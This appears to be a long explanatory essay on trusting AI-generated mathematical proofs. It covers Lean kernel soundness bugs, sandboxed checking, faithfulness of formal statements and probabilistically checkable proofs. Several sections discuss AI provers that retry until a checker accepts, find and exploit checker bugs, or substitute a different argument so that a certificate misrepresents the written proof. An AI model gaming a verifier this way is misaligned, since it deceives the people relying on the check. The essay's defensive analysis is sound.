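Six days before the Collatz fix, the Lean developers had released a fix for another bug, which Patrick Hulin had found with the help of OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026). Exploiting it required a malicious program in the same process as the kernel. Such a program already had cruder ways to make Lean accept bad proofs, so the bug gave attackers little new, and Comparator was immune to it. The release of 10 August listed further soundness fixes, including one for another bug that affected Comparator's users.

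In September, the developers fixed three more routes to a proof of False, all reported by Daniel Selsam of OpenAI, who used the company's internal models. The Lean Language Reference describes them as follows:

- The kernel stored its earlier answers about which expressions were equal and combined them, so a new answer could depend on which comparisons it had already made. An OpenAI agent produced two distinct exploits, and nanoda catches both.
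- In some unclear cases, the kernel treated an expression as though it were not a statement, when it should have rejected it. It then skipped a safeguard. Nanoda accepted this bogus proof as well.
- A counter in Lean's runtime, the support software that compiled Lean programs depend on, could overflow and corrupt the kernel's data on a machine with enough memory. Kernels that don't use the runtime were unaffected.

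All three need deliberately constructed input. A mathematician who writes ordinary Lean is very unlikely to hit one by accident.

The security company Trail of Bits reported a different kind of failure, in which the kernel was not at fault. The company's *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* presents a proof of the theorem a few lines long, with Lean's marks of approval beside it. Trail of Bits found the flaw while testing a new code review method with GPT-5.6.

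Lean's kernel normally carries out the calculations in a proof itself, which can be slow. Lean also offers a faster option, *native evaluation*, which compiles a calculation into machine code and adds the result to the proof as an axiom. In an extreme case, the logical definition of one function for cutting pieces out of a text gave an empty text, while its compiled version gave a non-empty one. Lean could therefore prove that an empty text was not empty, and from that contradiction it could prove anything.

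Anyone who asked Lean to list the theorem's axioms would have seen a fourth after the standard three, with a name that identifies native evaluation as its source. Lean tracks axioms through every result a theorem depends on, so this check takes one command however long the proof is.

### Checking proofs from an untrusted author

The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* distinguishes honest proof attempts, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which are meant to mislead. It classes unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious. This seems right even if the AI system intends no harm, since a system that keeps trying until the checker accepts its output may find a bug in the checker before it finds a proof. The guide describes four checks of increasing strength.

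| Check | What it establishes or exposes | What the user still trusts |
|---|---|---|
| Ticks in the editor | The kernel accepted a proof of this theorem from the imported files | The authors of those files, and that they left no gaps and added no false axioms |
| List of axioms | Gaps and extra axioms anywhere beneath the theorem | The honesty of those authors |
| Replay with lean4checker | Theorems that someone slipped past the kernel | That nobody has mounted a sophisticated attack |
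| Comparator | Code that changes what the statement means or tampers with the checking | The logic, the kernel, Comparator, its sandbox and the trusted copy of the statement |

The last two exist because a Lean file can contain programs as well as proofs, and building the file runs them. A hostile program in unread lines could alter Lean's working memory or attack the user's computer, and after that, checks on the same machine would provide little assurance.

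With Comparator, the user first writes the theorem's statement in her own file. Comparator then builds the untrusted proof inside a sandbox, an isolated environment from which programs should be unable to reach anything else. It exports the finished proof as plain data, replays that data through the kernel outside the sandbox, and compares the proved statement with the user's copy. According to the tool's instructions, which Ecosyste.ms reproduces, the user must not have compiled the untrusted file beforehand, because that could have changed her copy of the statement.

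Comparator blocks hostile programs, but hostile proofs still reach the kernel as data. If the kernel has a bug that such a proof can trigger, the proof passes, as the Collatz disproof did. The defence is to check each proof with several kernels.

Other programmers have written many checkers. In late November 2026, the Lean Kernel Arena, a public test site, listed 36, some of them variants of one another, in languages that include Rust, Haskell, C#, COBOL and the typesetting language TeX. The site runs each checker on 97 invalid proofs and 150 valid ones. The official kernel and nanoda rejected all the invalid proofs, but nine entries each accepted between one and six.

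Many of these tests check for a particular mistake, so a suite of this kind protects well against mistakes that somebody has already thought of. For example, Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "nat-rec-rules"* supplies a definition of the whole numbers with a wrong rule for calculating with them. A kernel should construct the right rule itself and compare it with the one supplied. A faulty kernel may compare the supplied rule with itself, which always passes. Nanoda accepted the proof in this test until its author fixed the kernel.

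Proving a kernel correct can rule out mistakes that are not yet known. *Lean4Lean* (2024) presents a kernel written in Lean, with the aim of verifying it in Lean. It argues that ordinary testing is weak against soundness bugs, which tend to occur where "the developer did not even consider the error condition". A proof of correctness has to cover every case, including those.

Such a proof would still leave some risks. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, Lean cannot prove the consistency of its own full logic unless that logic is inconsistent, so the proof would have to assume the logic is sound. The proof would also cover only the kernel's code, but a kernel written in Lean runs on Lean's runtime, which had one of the September bugs. Lean4Lean is not a fully independent check either. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"* notes that it derives from the official kernel and probably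 shares some of its bugs, and the bug behind the Collatz disproof did affect it. In the Arena's tests, it rejected all 97 invalid proofs but also 7 of the valid ones, which is a safer error than accepting invalid proofs.

A correct kernel does not prevent a file from deceiving its reader. *Adversarial inputs*, a guide to type checking in Lean, warns that a logically sound file can still fool a human, for instance by redefining something deep in the material that a referee will not examine.

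### When the prover searches for checker bugs

When a prover is trying to write a valid proof, the remaining risk from the kernel is very small. Triggering the known bugs takes unusual, deliberate constructions, and if a second kernel also checks the proof, an accidental error gets through only when both kernels miss it. If each kernel independently missed one such error in a million, both would miss one in a trillion.

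That multiplication doesn't hold for a prover that is looking for bugs. If it needs a month to find a usable bug in each kernel, it needs about two months to defeat both, plus the time to fit the two bugs into one proof. Each extra kernel adds to the prover's work instead of multiplying it, and sometimes adds nothing, as when the official kernel and nanoda both accepted the same bogus proof in September. The checkers are also public, so a prover can test a forgery on all of them before submitting it.

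Between 22 July and 14 September 2026, the Lean developers released fixes for at least eight soundness bugs in the kernel and the code around it. This may be good news, because each fix removes a way to get a false theorem accepted, and the new defensive checks may block others that nobody has found. It could also mean that strong AI models have made such bugs easy to find and that many are left. Nobody has a reliable estimate of how many remain. The people who found these bugs reported them, but a prover trying to exploit one would have a reason to keep it secret.

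The user has one lasting advantage, because checkers keep improving after a proof is submitted but the proof cannot change. A forgery that passes every kernel today must also pass every later version and any kernel written after the prover's search. The Collatz disproof lasted three days before someone reported the bug behind it. For a result that matters, it is therefore worth keeping the exported proof, rechecking it after each soundness fix, and commissioning a new kernel written independently of the old ones. A user who must act on the day the proof arrives benefits less, because she can use only kernels that the prover could already have tested the proof against.

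## Whether the proved statement is the intended one

Even a kernel without bugs certifies only the formal statement it is given, under the definitions that statement uses. It does not check the English sentence that a mathematician wanted to prove, or the written proof accompanying the code.

Formalising a written proof requires translating both the theorem's statement and the argument for it into a formal language, and either translation can fail. A translation is *faithful* if the formal version means the same as the original text. Mathematicians call translation by an AI system *autoformalisation*. If the translation of the statement is unfaithful, the kernel certifies a different theorem. If only the translation of the argument is unfaithful, the kernel still certifies the intended theorem, but the written proof may contain errors that nobody has found.

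### Small slips in a statement

Goldbach's conjecture, which dates from 1742, is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. A single mistake in stating it can turn it into a problem a beginner could settle.

| Slip | Formal version, in words | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Missing hypothesis | Every number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes | False, because 11 is not |
| Extra hypothesis | Every even prime greater than 2 is the sum of two primes | True, because there are no such primes |
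| Weaker conclusion | Every even number greater than 2 is the sum of a prime and a positive whole number | True, because *n* = 2 + (*n* − 2) |
| Wrong definition | The original words, with "prime" defined as "divisible by 1 and by itself" | True, because every positive whole number is then "prime" |

Lean would accept a disproof of the first version and proofs of the other three. The wrong definition is the hardest error to notice, because the theorem looks correct and the error may be in another file.

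Some of Lean's own conventions can also surprise a reader. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, point out that the Mathlib function for the least member of a set of natural numbers returns 0 when the set is empty. With this function, Lean can prove that the smallest even prime greater than 2 is less than 3, although no such prime exists.

### Erdős problem 124

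The mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of open problems, which Thomas Bloom lists on a website. In late 2025, Boris Alexeev gave problem 124 to Aristotle, an AI system from the company Harmonic. Within hours, Aristotle found a proof and wrote it in Lean.

The problem starts from a few whole numbers, called bases, each at least 3. The fractions 1/(*d* − 1), one for each base *d*, must add up to at least 1. The bases 3, 4 and 7 meet this condition because 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1. Their powers, including a 1 for each base, are 1, 1, 1, 3, 4, 7, 9, 16, 27, 49 and so on. The problem is to determine which numbers can be made by adding entries from this list, using each entry at most once.

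In the version on the website, every positive whole number can be made, and the proof is short. Let *x* be any entry greater than 1. For a base *d*, let *dᵐ* be the first power that is at least *x*. The smaller powers of *d* add up to (*dᵐ* − 1)/(*d* − 1), which is at least (*x* − 1)/(*d* − 1). Over all the bases, the entries smaller than *x* therefore add up to at least *x* − 1, so *x* is at most one more than their sum. The three 1s make every number up to 3, adding 3 extends the range to 6, adding 4 extends it to 10, and so on without a gap. This last step is a case of a known result called Brown's criterion.

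Erdős had posed a harder problem in a 1996 paper with Burr, Graham and Li. It removes the 1s, and possibly more of the low powers, and asks whether only finitely many numbers then cannot be made. Without the 1s, the bases 3, 4 and 7 cannot make 1, 2, 5 or 6, and the short proof fails. The harder problem also needs a condition on the common factors of the bases, because if all the bases are even and the 1s are removed, every sum is even. Terence Tao explained that Erdős had left out a key hypothesis in two of the three papers that state the problem, and that nobody had noticed until Aristotle solved the easier version. Alexeev said in summary that Aristotle had solved "a" version of the problem but not "the" version.

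The mismatch was between the website's wording and the 1996 problem. The Lean statement agreed with the website, so autoformalisation had not failed, and comparing the code with the website could not have revealed the mismatch. The proof was still useful because it answered a question that Erdős had asked in print and exposed the missing hypothesis.

### How often formal statements go wrong

In spring 2026, Meta announced that its AI systems had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, producing 45,000 verified declarations in about 500,000 lines of code. Bastounis and colleagues describe how members of the Lean community then examined the results. Meta claimed to have formalised 56% of the target statements in one book, but Jack McCarthy could not find one without a fatal error and put the true figure at 0%. Brian Nugent found that the system had proved about 60% of the book on algebraic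 geometry, apparently just the results that Mathlib already contained.

These are forum posts about individual books, so they do not give an error rate for the whole project. But they show that accepted statements can far outnumber faithful ones. Meta had also checked the translations for faithfulness, mainly with other AI systems, and those checks missed errors that Lean experts found quickly.

### Ways to check a statement

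One safeguard is to take the statement from a source that other people have already examined. Mathlib includes statements of Fermat's Last Theorem and the Riemann Hypothesis, and Comparator can confirm that the conclusion of an untrusted proof matches a trusted copy of the statement. Rute (2025), in *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems*, a discussion on the Lean community's forum, called for such trusted files for many more open problems, but warned that the files could themselves be wrong.

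This safeguard works best for famous problems. In the same discussion, Elliot Glazer thought that the Lean statement of the Riemann Hypothesis had by then been thoroughly scrutinized. Timothy Chow replied that an ordinary lemma in a new paper is much harder to check. No library has a statement to compare it with, and the average referee would struggle to tell whether the Lean version says the same thing, even with a cooperative author.

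*Test lemmas* help check that a definition is the intended one. Joseph Myers pointed out that a new definition may need a body of supporting results before people can be confident that it means what its author intended. For a definition of "prime", one might prove that 7 is prime and 8 is not. The wrong definition in the Goldbach table fails the second test because it makes 8 prime. The author can also exhibit an object that meets all of a theorem's hypotheses, which nobody could do for "even primes greater than 2". But test lemmas are only spot checks, and a definition that wrongly counted 1 as prime could still pass the tests for 7 and 8.

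Two people can also formalise the same statement independently and then prove in Lean that their versions are equivalent. The kernel checks that proof, so the comparison will usually expose a mistake that only one of them made. If the source text is wrong, though, both may copy the error, as two people working from the website's version of problem 124 probably would have.

For these reasons, an expert still needs to read the statement and every definition it depends on. This is often feasible even when the proof is far too long to read. Problems in Lean's public benchmark for AI formalisation, for example, should need mostly existing Mathlib definitions and perhaps a page of extra material, and reviewers check each problem before accepting it. Other statements need more supporting material. Myers counted over 4,000 lines of supporting Lean files in Formal Conjectures, Google DeepMind's collection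 of open problems. The expert has to know both the mathematics and Lean. Glazer thought the best advice for a puzzled referee was probably to consult a Lean expert.

### A limit on automatic translation

Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no AI system can handle every text correctly. In their example, a textbook author chooses a polynomial *p*(*n*, *x*₁, …, *xₖ*) with whole-number coefficients. She defines *N* as the smallest natural number *n* for which *p* = 0 has no solution in natural numbers *x*₁, …, *xₖ*. She sets *r* = 1/(*N* + 1) and remarks that (*r* + 1)² = *r*² + 2*r* + 1.

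The identity is elementary algebra, but it is meaningful only if *N* exists. If *p* is *x*₁ + *x*₂ − *n*, then *x*₁ = *n* and *x*₂ = 0 is a solution for every *n*, so *N* does not exist. A careless translation into Lean uses the least-member function, which sets *N* to 0 and *r* to 1 without an error, and Lean accepts the identity. A faithful translator would have to notice that *N* does not exist and refuse to translate the statement.

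No algorithm can always tell when to refuse. A polynomial in enough variables can encode a computer program, so that *p* = 0 has a solution for a given *n* exactly when the program eventually stops on input *n*. Then *N* exists exactly when the program runs forever on some input. Bastounis and colleagues show that, with nine or more of the variables *x*, no algorithm can decide for every polynomial whether *N* exists. Even an algorithm with an oracle for the halting problem, which reports whether any given program stops on a given input, cannot do this. More elaborate definitions make the question harder, without any upper limit, which is why Bastounis and colleagues describe faithful autoformalisation as "harder than any computational problem".

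The theorem rules out a translator that always answers, and answers correctly, whatever text it receives. It doesn't show that any particular paper is hard to translate. The same limit applies to human translators if they work by an algorithm, yet people still formalise mathematics. A translator may also say that it does not know, or ask the author to prove that *N* exists, which she should have done anyway. Meta's textbooks are better evidence of how far to trust today's systems.

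### A wrong proof with a correct certificate

Even when the formal statement is right, the formal proof may not follow the written one. Bastounis and colleagues demonstrate this with the polynomial *p*(*x*) = *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1, which is never negative when *x* ≥ −1. They wrote a false proof of this true statement, based on the factorisation

*p*(*x*) = (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)².

The factorisation is wrong, because at *x* = 0 the polynomial equals 1 and the product equals −1. They then asked ChatGPT, running GPT-6 Astra, to write the argument as a Lean proof. It found the correct factorisation, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), and returned a correct proof, which Lean accepted. A student who took this as confirmation of her own argument would be mistaken, because Lean checked a proof that used a different factorisation.

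The AI system revises its Lean code until Lean accepts it, which encourages such repairs because Lean checks only whether the code proves the theorem. If the written proof is wrong, a translation that follows it closely will fail, so the system can succeed only by departing from it. The repair is useful to someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true, but the certificate doesn't apply to the written proof, which is still wrong.

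### OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe the motion of fluids. One of the Clay Mathematics Institute's Millennium Prize Problems asks whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* that such a flow can, and released a written proof and a Lean formalisation. According to the company's account, which Simon Willison quotes, its agents found the proof after about 88 hours, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to formalise and verify it.

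Scientific American reported that certification in Lean "all but guarantees its correctness". Bastounis and colleagues agree that the Lean code proves the theorem, but they dispute that it certifies the written paper, because they found places where the code and the paper differ.

Their main example is Lemma 8.6, which concerns an operator *N* that differentiates a function in a fixed direction. Its inverse, *N*⁻¹, recovers a function from that derivative. The lemma limits how large *N*⁻¹*F* and its derivatives up to order *m* can be, given limits on the derivatives of *F*:

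- The paper needs limits on the derivatives of *F* up to order *m* + 4.
- The closest theorem in the Lean code needs limits up to order *m* + 5.

The Lean theorem is weaker because it assumes more about *F*. The difference comes from the proofs. Both proofs break *F* into waves and add up their contributions, and inverting *N* multiplies the contribution of a wave of frequency *k* by roughly |*k*|. With four extra derivatives, the contributions shrink like 1/|*k*|³, which is fast enough for their sum to be finite in two dimensions. The Lean proof uses a fifth derivative, so its contributions shrink like 1/|*k*|⁴.

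In a second example, an estimate of a pressure term, the Lean version proves a different bound by a different argument. The paper's bound depends only on the size of the velocity difference between two solutions, while the Lean bound also depends on how rapidly that difference varies in space.

None of this shows that the written proof is wrong, and Bastounis and colleagues expressly make no claim either way. The sum in the paper's version of Lemma 8.6 does converge, and the weaker lemma was still strong enough for the Lean proof to reach its final theorem. The mismatch affects people who want to use the paper's intermediate results. Anyone who cites the four-derivative estimate relies on the written argument, which needs a referee like any other. The comparison covers only two estimates, because checking each one by hand took a long time. Based on a preliminary look, Bastounis and colleagues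 expect to find substantial mistranslations in OpenAI's companion paper on the Euler equations.

### Checking the steps that someone wrote

To certify a written argument, a checker has to formalise its individual steps as well as its conclusion. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *FaithSieve*, explain how this can go wrong. Suppose a proof derives *b* from *a*, and then *c* from *b*. A strong AI prover may prove directly that *a* implies *c*, but this certifies neither of the written steps. For example:

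- *a*: *n* is divisible by 6.
- *b*: *n* is divisible by 4.
- *c*: *n* is even.

*a* and *b* each imply *c*, but *a* does not imply *b*, since 6 is not divisible by 4. Wang and colleagues call this problem a *locality mismatch*, because the formal check covers a larger stretch of reasoning than the step in question.

Their system, FaithSieve, looks for the first error in a written proof. It splits the proof into small transitions and records the assumptions and the goal before and after each one. It then turns selected transitions into explicit claims, such as "these cases cover every possibility", and translates many of them into Lean. Before it counts Lean's verdict as evidence, it scores the translation from 0 to 1 with the formula

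*S* = √(*P* × *C*) × *H*,

where *P* measures how well the translation preserves the premises, *C* does the same for the conclusion, and *H* for the meaning as a whole. Because the formula multiplies the parts, a translation with perfect premises and an entirely different conclusion scores 0.

Wang and colleagues tested FaithSieve on 350 olympiad-style problems, each with a written proof that experts had checked. For 81.43% of the proofs, FaithSieve correctly identified the first wrong step or correctly reported that there was none. Its underlying model, GPT-5.4, did so for 72.29% when it judged the proofs directly. On 200 university-level problems, the figures were 84.5% and 75%.

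FaithSieve is an improvement, but it still gets at least about one proof in six wrong and lacks a kernel's guarantee. Formal checks take a lot of resources, so it applies them only around the earliest transition that a language model flags as suspicious. It can therefore miss an error in a transition that the model doesn't flag. Its faithfulness scores also depend on judgements about meaning, which no kernel can verify.

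### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts that an internal model had produced on 372 problems. The company had given the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. Only some manuscripts came with Lean proofs, and OpenAI acknowledged that the unformalised results might contain errors.

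The first errors emerged within a day. Retraction Watch reported that OpenAI had withdrawn three manuscripts because of a sign error, which invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. The company also revised 14 others, repairing proofs or correcting statements in some of them. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* credits an internal audit with finding the sign error, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts.

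Infobae reported that by late November the repository listed formalisations for about 42% of the main results. A reader who accepts the formal statement of one of these results has good reason to accept the theorem, but should still be careful with the written proof. For the other results, the reader has only the written proof. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, was concerned about this unformalised majority. He expected most of the manuscripts to turn out to be correct or fixable, but some to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

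OpenAI withdrew or revised 17 manuscripts in the first days, about 2.4% of the total. This share is a poor guide to the final error rate, since few people had read the manuscripts by then. It also combines serious errors with minor corrections, and the reports do not separate formalised manuscripts from unformalised ones. Alex Townsend of Cornell University thought OpenAI should have announced the Lean-verified manuscripts first, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Mathematicians would then at least have known where to direct their scrutiny. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty manuscripts in his own field and found seven relevant, and only one had a Lean verification.

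### Certified but hard to learn from

Mathematicians read a proof to learn why the theorem is true and whether the methods will solve other problems, as well as to check that it is correct. In NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), James Maynard said that it had been very difficult to extract any human understanding from the 166-page Navier–Stokes proof. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University said that the paper doesn't explain which parts are important and which are routine, but he thought it could help the field after serious rewriting. The theorem can still be true despite both complaints, and NPR found few mathematicians who doubted it, largely because of the Lean code.

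Some of the October manuscripts drew similar reactions. According to 24 Kanal, Melissa Lee of Monash University said a senior colleague tried to read the manuscript on one of his favourite problems and found it so hard to follow that, as a journal referee, he would have rejected it at once.

For some purposes, a certificate alone is enough. An engineer who needs to know that a formula is correct may not care why, and a mathematician can build on a formalised theorem without reading its proof. Understanding has to come from the written account, which the kernel does not check. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) observes that researchers now use Lean as a time-stamp, to claim a theorem before they have written an explanation of it. If the eventual write-up contains an error, readers may be slow to suspect it because they already know that the theorem is true.

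## Checking a long proof by reading a few bits

Reading a random sample of lines is a poor way to check a long proof, because a proof of a false statement can be correct in every line but one. Suppose a million-line proof has one bad line, and someone who cannot run a kernel on it reads 100 lines at random instead. Her chance of finding the bad line is 1 in 10,000. For an even chance, she would have to read half a million lines.

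Computer scientists have found a proof format that removes this weakness. Radhakrishnan and Sudan (2006), in *On Dinur's Proof of the PCP Theorem*, describe it as one in which correct theorems still have perfectly valid proofs, but any supposed proof of a false statement is evidently wrong. A few random probes are then enough to expose the false proof. A proof in this format is called a *probabilistically checkable proof*, or PCP.

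A proof can be converted into a surprisingly different format. In an example from Radhakrishnan and Sudan, a computer takes a statement and a limit of 10,000 pages and quickly produces three enormous whole numbers *N*, *L* and *U*. The statement has a proof within that limit exactly when *N* has a divisor between *L* and *U*. The divisor serves as the proof, and checking it takes a single long division. That check still reads every digit, whereas a PCP's verifier reads only a few bits.

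### The verifier and its limits

Four quantities describe a PCP verifier:

- **Randomness.** The verifier tosses *r* coins to decide where to look.
- **Queries.** It reads *q* bits of the proof.
- **Completeness.** If the claim is true and the prover has written the proof properly, the verifier accepts, usually with probability 1.
- **Soundness.** If the claim is false, the verifier accepts with at most a stated probability, usually 1/2, whatever the prover has written.

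The prover has to finish writing before the verifier tosses the coins. A prover that knew the results in advance could put acceptable bits in the few places the verifier would read and fill the rest with nonsense.

The number of coins also limits how long a useful proof can be. With *r* coins there are 2*ʳ* possible outcomes, and the verifier reads *q* bits for each, so it can reach at most *q* × 2*ʳ* positions across all outcomes. With forty coins and three queries, the limit is about 3.3 trillion positions.

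Sanjeev Arora and Shmuel Safra, and then Arora with Carsten Lund, Rajeev Motwani, Madhu Sudan and Mario Szegedy, proved the *PCP theorem* in 1992. Suppose someone claims that a statement has a formal proof of at most *n* symbols. By the theorem, anyone who has such a proof can convert it into a PCP whose length is at most a fixed power of *n*. The verifier tosses a number of coins proportional to log *n* and reads the same number of bits whether *n* is a thousand or a trillion. It always accepts a properly converted proof. If the statement has no proof that short, the verifier rejects with probability at least 1/2, and 20 independent repetitions reduce the chance of a wrong acceptance to less than one in a million.

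Radhakrishnan and Sudan report an estimate that the fixed number was about a million bits for the original verifier. Johan Håstad later reduced it to three bits, with a chance of wrong acceptance only slightly above 1/2.

### The theorem as a gap

An equivalent form of the theorem is about constraints, such as the rule that regions sharing a border on a map must have different colours. If a map has a million borders and three colours are not quite enough, the best colouring may break the rule at only one border.

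The second form of the PCP theorem gives an efficient way to turn any such puzzle into a new one with a gap. If the old puzzle has a solution, some assignment of values meets all the new constraints, and if it has none, every assignment breaks at least half of them. A checker who tests one random constraint then catches a false claim that the puzzle has a solution at least half the time.

*The PCP Theorem by Gap Amplification* (Dinur, 2007) explains why the two forms are equivalent. For each possible run of coin tosses, the verifier reads a few fixed positions in the proof, accepting some combinations of bits and rejecting others. Each run therefore defines one constraint, and the verifier's chance of rejecting a written proof is exactly the fraction of constraints that the proof breaks. Conversely, a puzzle with a gap gives a verifier that picks one constraint at random and checks it.

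Dinur's proof of the theorem starts from the ordinary puzzle, where perhaps one constraint in a million is broken, and repeatedly doubles that fraction. The map is treated as a network in which linked nodes must have different colours. In the new puzzle, each node holds a list of colours for itself and every node within a few steps of it. A new constraint connects two nodes at the ends of a short walk. Their lists must agree wherever they overlap, and the listed colours must satisfy all the old constraints between the two neighbourhoods. A bad link in the old network now affects every new constraint whose lists cover it. The lists make each node's entry longer, so Dinur re-encodes the entries in a small alphabet before the next round.

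Fourteen doublings raise the broken fraction from one in a million to above 1%, which is high enough for repeated checks to find a break. But each round enlarges the puzzle by some constant factor. If that factor were ten, 14 rounds would make the puzzle 100 trillion times larger. The growth is still polynomial, which is all the theorem guarantees, but nobody could store the result.

### Testing a table of sums

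The linearity test of Manuel Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld shows how a suitable encoding makes errors easy to find. Add bits so that 1 + 1 = 0, and add strings of bits position by position, so that 011 + 110 = 101. A function *f* that gives one bit for each string is *linear* if

*f*(*x*) + *f*(*y*) = *f*(*x* + *y*)

for all strings *x* and *y*. The linear functions are exactly those that add up the bits in some fixed set of positions. This one adds the first and third bits:

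| *x* | 000 | 001 | 010 | 011 | 100 | 101 | 110 | 111 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *f*(*x*) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The bottom row, 01011010, encodes the message 101, whose 1s mark the positions to add. The encoding of 100 is 00001111. The two messages differ in one of their three bits, but their encodings differ in four of eight.

Encodings of different messages differ in exactly half their entries. At any position where two messages differ, flipping that bit of *x* changes one function's value and not the other's, so the inputs on which the functions agree pair off with those on which they disagree. A prover that wants to change one bit of the message must therefore change half the table. If it changes fewer entries, the table no longer encodes any message.

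The test looks for such improper tables. It picks *x* and *y* at random, reads *f* at *x*, *y* and *x* + *y*, and rejects if the equation fails. A linear function always passes. *Linearity Testing in Characteristic Two*, by Bellare, Coppersmith and colleagues, proves that the chance of rejection is at least the fraction of entries that must change to make the table linear. If the table differs from every linear function on at least a quarter of the inputs, each test rejects it with probability at least 1/4, and the chance that 20 tests all miss it is at most (3/4)²⁰, or about 0.3%. The 20 tests read 60 bits in total, however long the table is.

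Another bound that Bellare and colleagues cite shows that the true odds are better than that. When the distance is exactly a quarter, each test has at least a 3/8 chance of rejecting the table, so all 20 tests accept it less than once in 10,000 attempts.

Hansen and Rasmussen (2010), in *PCP based on Linearity Testing*, give a short proof of the simpler bound. For each linear function *L*, let *c_L* be the fraction of inputs on which *f* agrees with *L*, minus the fraction on which it disagrees. Fourier analysis supplies two facts:

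- The squares of all the *c_L* add up to 1.
- The cubes of all the *c_L* add up to the test's chance of passing minus its chance of failing.

Let *c* be the largest *c_L*. The sum of the cubes is at most *c* times the sum of the squares. The squares sum to 1, so the sum of the cubes is at most *c*. If *δ* is the distance from *f* to the nearest linear function, then *c* = 1 − 2*δ*. If *p* is the chance of rejection, the sum of the cubes is 1 − 2*p*. So 1 − 2*p* ≤ 1 − 2*δ*, which means *p* ≥ *δ*.

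A table with only a few wrong entries will usually pass, so the verifier does not read *f*(*x*) directly. It picks a random string *s* and computes *f*(*x* + *s*) + *f*(*s*), which equals *f*(*x*) if *f* is linear. Each lookup lands in a random place, so if one entry in a thousand is wrong, this gives the right value with probability at least 99.8%, even if the prover has deliberately spoiled the entry at *x*.

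### From the test to a proof system

A table that passes the test encodes some message, but the message may not be a proof of anything. Hansen and Rasmussen therefore add checks on the message's content.

The first step is to write the claim as a set of equations between unknown bits, in which no term multiplies more than two of them. This form suits computations, because a circuit that outputs *z* = 1 exactly when *x* and *y* are both 1 obeys the equation *z* = *xy*. Running a kernel on a formal proof is also a computation, so such equations can express the claim "the kernel accepts some proof of this theorem with at most *n* symbols". A solution *u* lists every bit in the run.

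The prover writes two tables. Table *f* gives the sum of the bits of *u* over every possible set of positions, and table *g* gives the sum of the products *uᵢuⱼ* over every possible set of pairs. The verifier then makes three checks:

1. **Linearity.** It applies the linearity test to both tables. From then on it uses the two-lookup method to read them.
2. **Consistency.** The tables must come from the same *u*. The verifier picks two random sets of positions, reads the two sums from *f* and multiplies them. The result must equal the sum of all the cross products, which is a single entry of *g*. If the tables don't match, this fails with probability at least 1/4.
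3. **The equations.** The verifier tosses a coin for each equation and adds up the ones that come up heads. The left side of the total is a sum of products of the bits of *u*, so it is again a single entry of *g*.

The third check can catch one bad line in a million. Suppose *u* breaks just one equation. The total is wrong if the coin for that equation comes up heads and right otherwise, so the check catches the error half the time. If *u* breaks several equations, the chance is still exactly 1/2, because the coin for any one of them determines whether the total is right. The verifier repeats each check a constant number of times, and Hansen and Rasmussen's version accepts a false claim with probability at most 0.4.

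This system reads only a constant number of bits, but the proof is extremely long. If the solution *u* has *n* bits, the two tables have 2*ⁿ* and 2 to the power *n*² entries. For a 10-bit solution, the second table has about 10³⁰ entries.

### Shorter proofs from polynomials

Polynomials spread errors with a much shorter encoding. The 101 numbers in a message can serve as the coefficients of a polynomial of degree at most 100. The encoding lists the polynomial's values at 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 10,006, keeping only the remainders after division by the prime 10,007. Two different polynomials of degree at most 100 agree at no more than 100 of those points. Changing one number in the message therefore changes at least 99% of the encoding, which is only about 100 times as long as the message.

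*A Simple Algebraic Proof of the PCP Theorem* (Amireddy, Behera and colleagues, 2026) uses polynomials in several variables to encode a three-colouring of a network. The verifier needs an equivalent of the linearity test to establish that a table holds the values of a low-degree polynomial. The prover therefore supplies a second table, which describes the polynomial along every straight line through the space of inputs. The verifier picks a random line and a random point on it, and checks that the two tables agree there. The construction then encodes the entries of both tables again, so that the verifier can compare them by reading a constant number of bits.

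Earlier constructions of this kind needed a complicated process to nest one proof system inside another. Amireddy and colleagues avoid that process, and their instructions for the prover and for the verifier each take about a page of pseudocode. This makes their construction easier to inspect, though short, simple instructions can still require a lot of computing. Dinur's method turns a proof of length *n* into one whose length is *n* times a power of log *n*, and the verifier still makes only a constant number of queries.

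### Questioning the prover

In an *interactive proof*, the verifier asks random questions and the prover computes each answer as needed, instead of writing out the long table in advance. Many such systems use the *sum-check protocol*, in which the prover convinces the verifier that it has correctly added up a polynomial's values at a huge number of points.

For a small example, let *g*(*x*, *y*) = 2*x* + *xy* + 3*y*, and suppose the prover claims that the values of *g* add up to 11 when *x* and *y* each run over 0 and 1. The four values are 0, 3, 2 and 6, so the claim is true. The verifier can confirm it without adding them up:

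1. The prover leaves *x* open, sums over *y* and sends the result, 5*x* + 3. The verifier puts in 0 and 1, gets 3 + 8 = 11 and continues.
2. The verifier picks a random number for *x*, say 7. Since 5 × 7 + 3 = 38, the claim is now that *g*(7, 0) + *g*(7, 1) = 38.
3. The prover leaves *y* open and sends *g*(7, *y*) = 14 + 10*y*. The verifier puts in 0 and 1, gets 14 + 24 = 38 and continues.
4. The verifier picks a random number for *y*, say 4, which gives 54. It computes *g*(7, 4) itself, also gets 54, and accepts.

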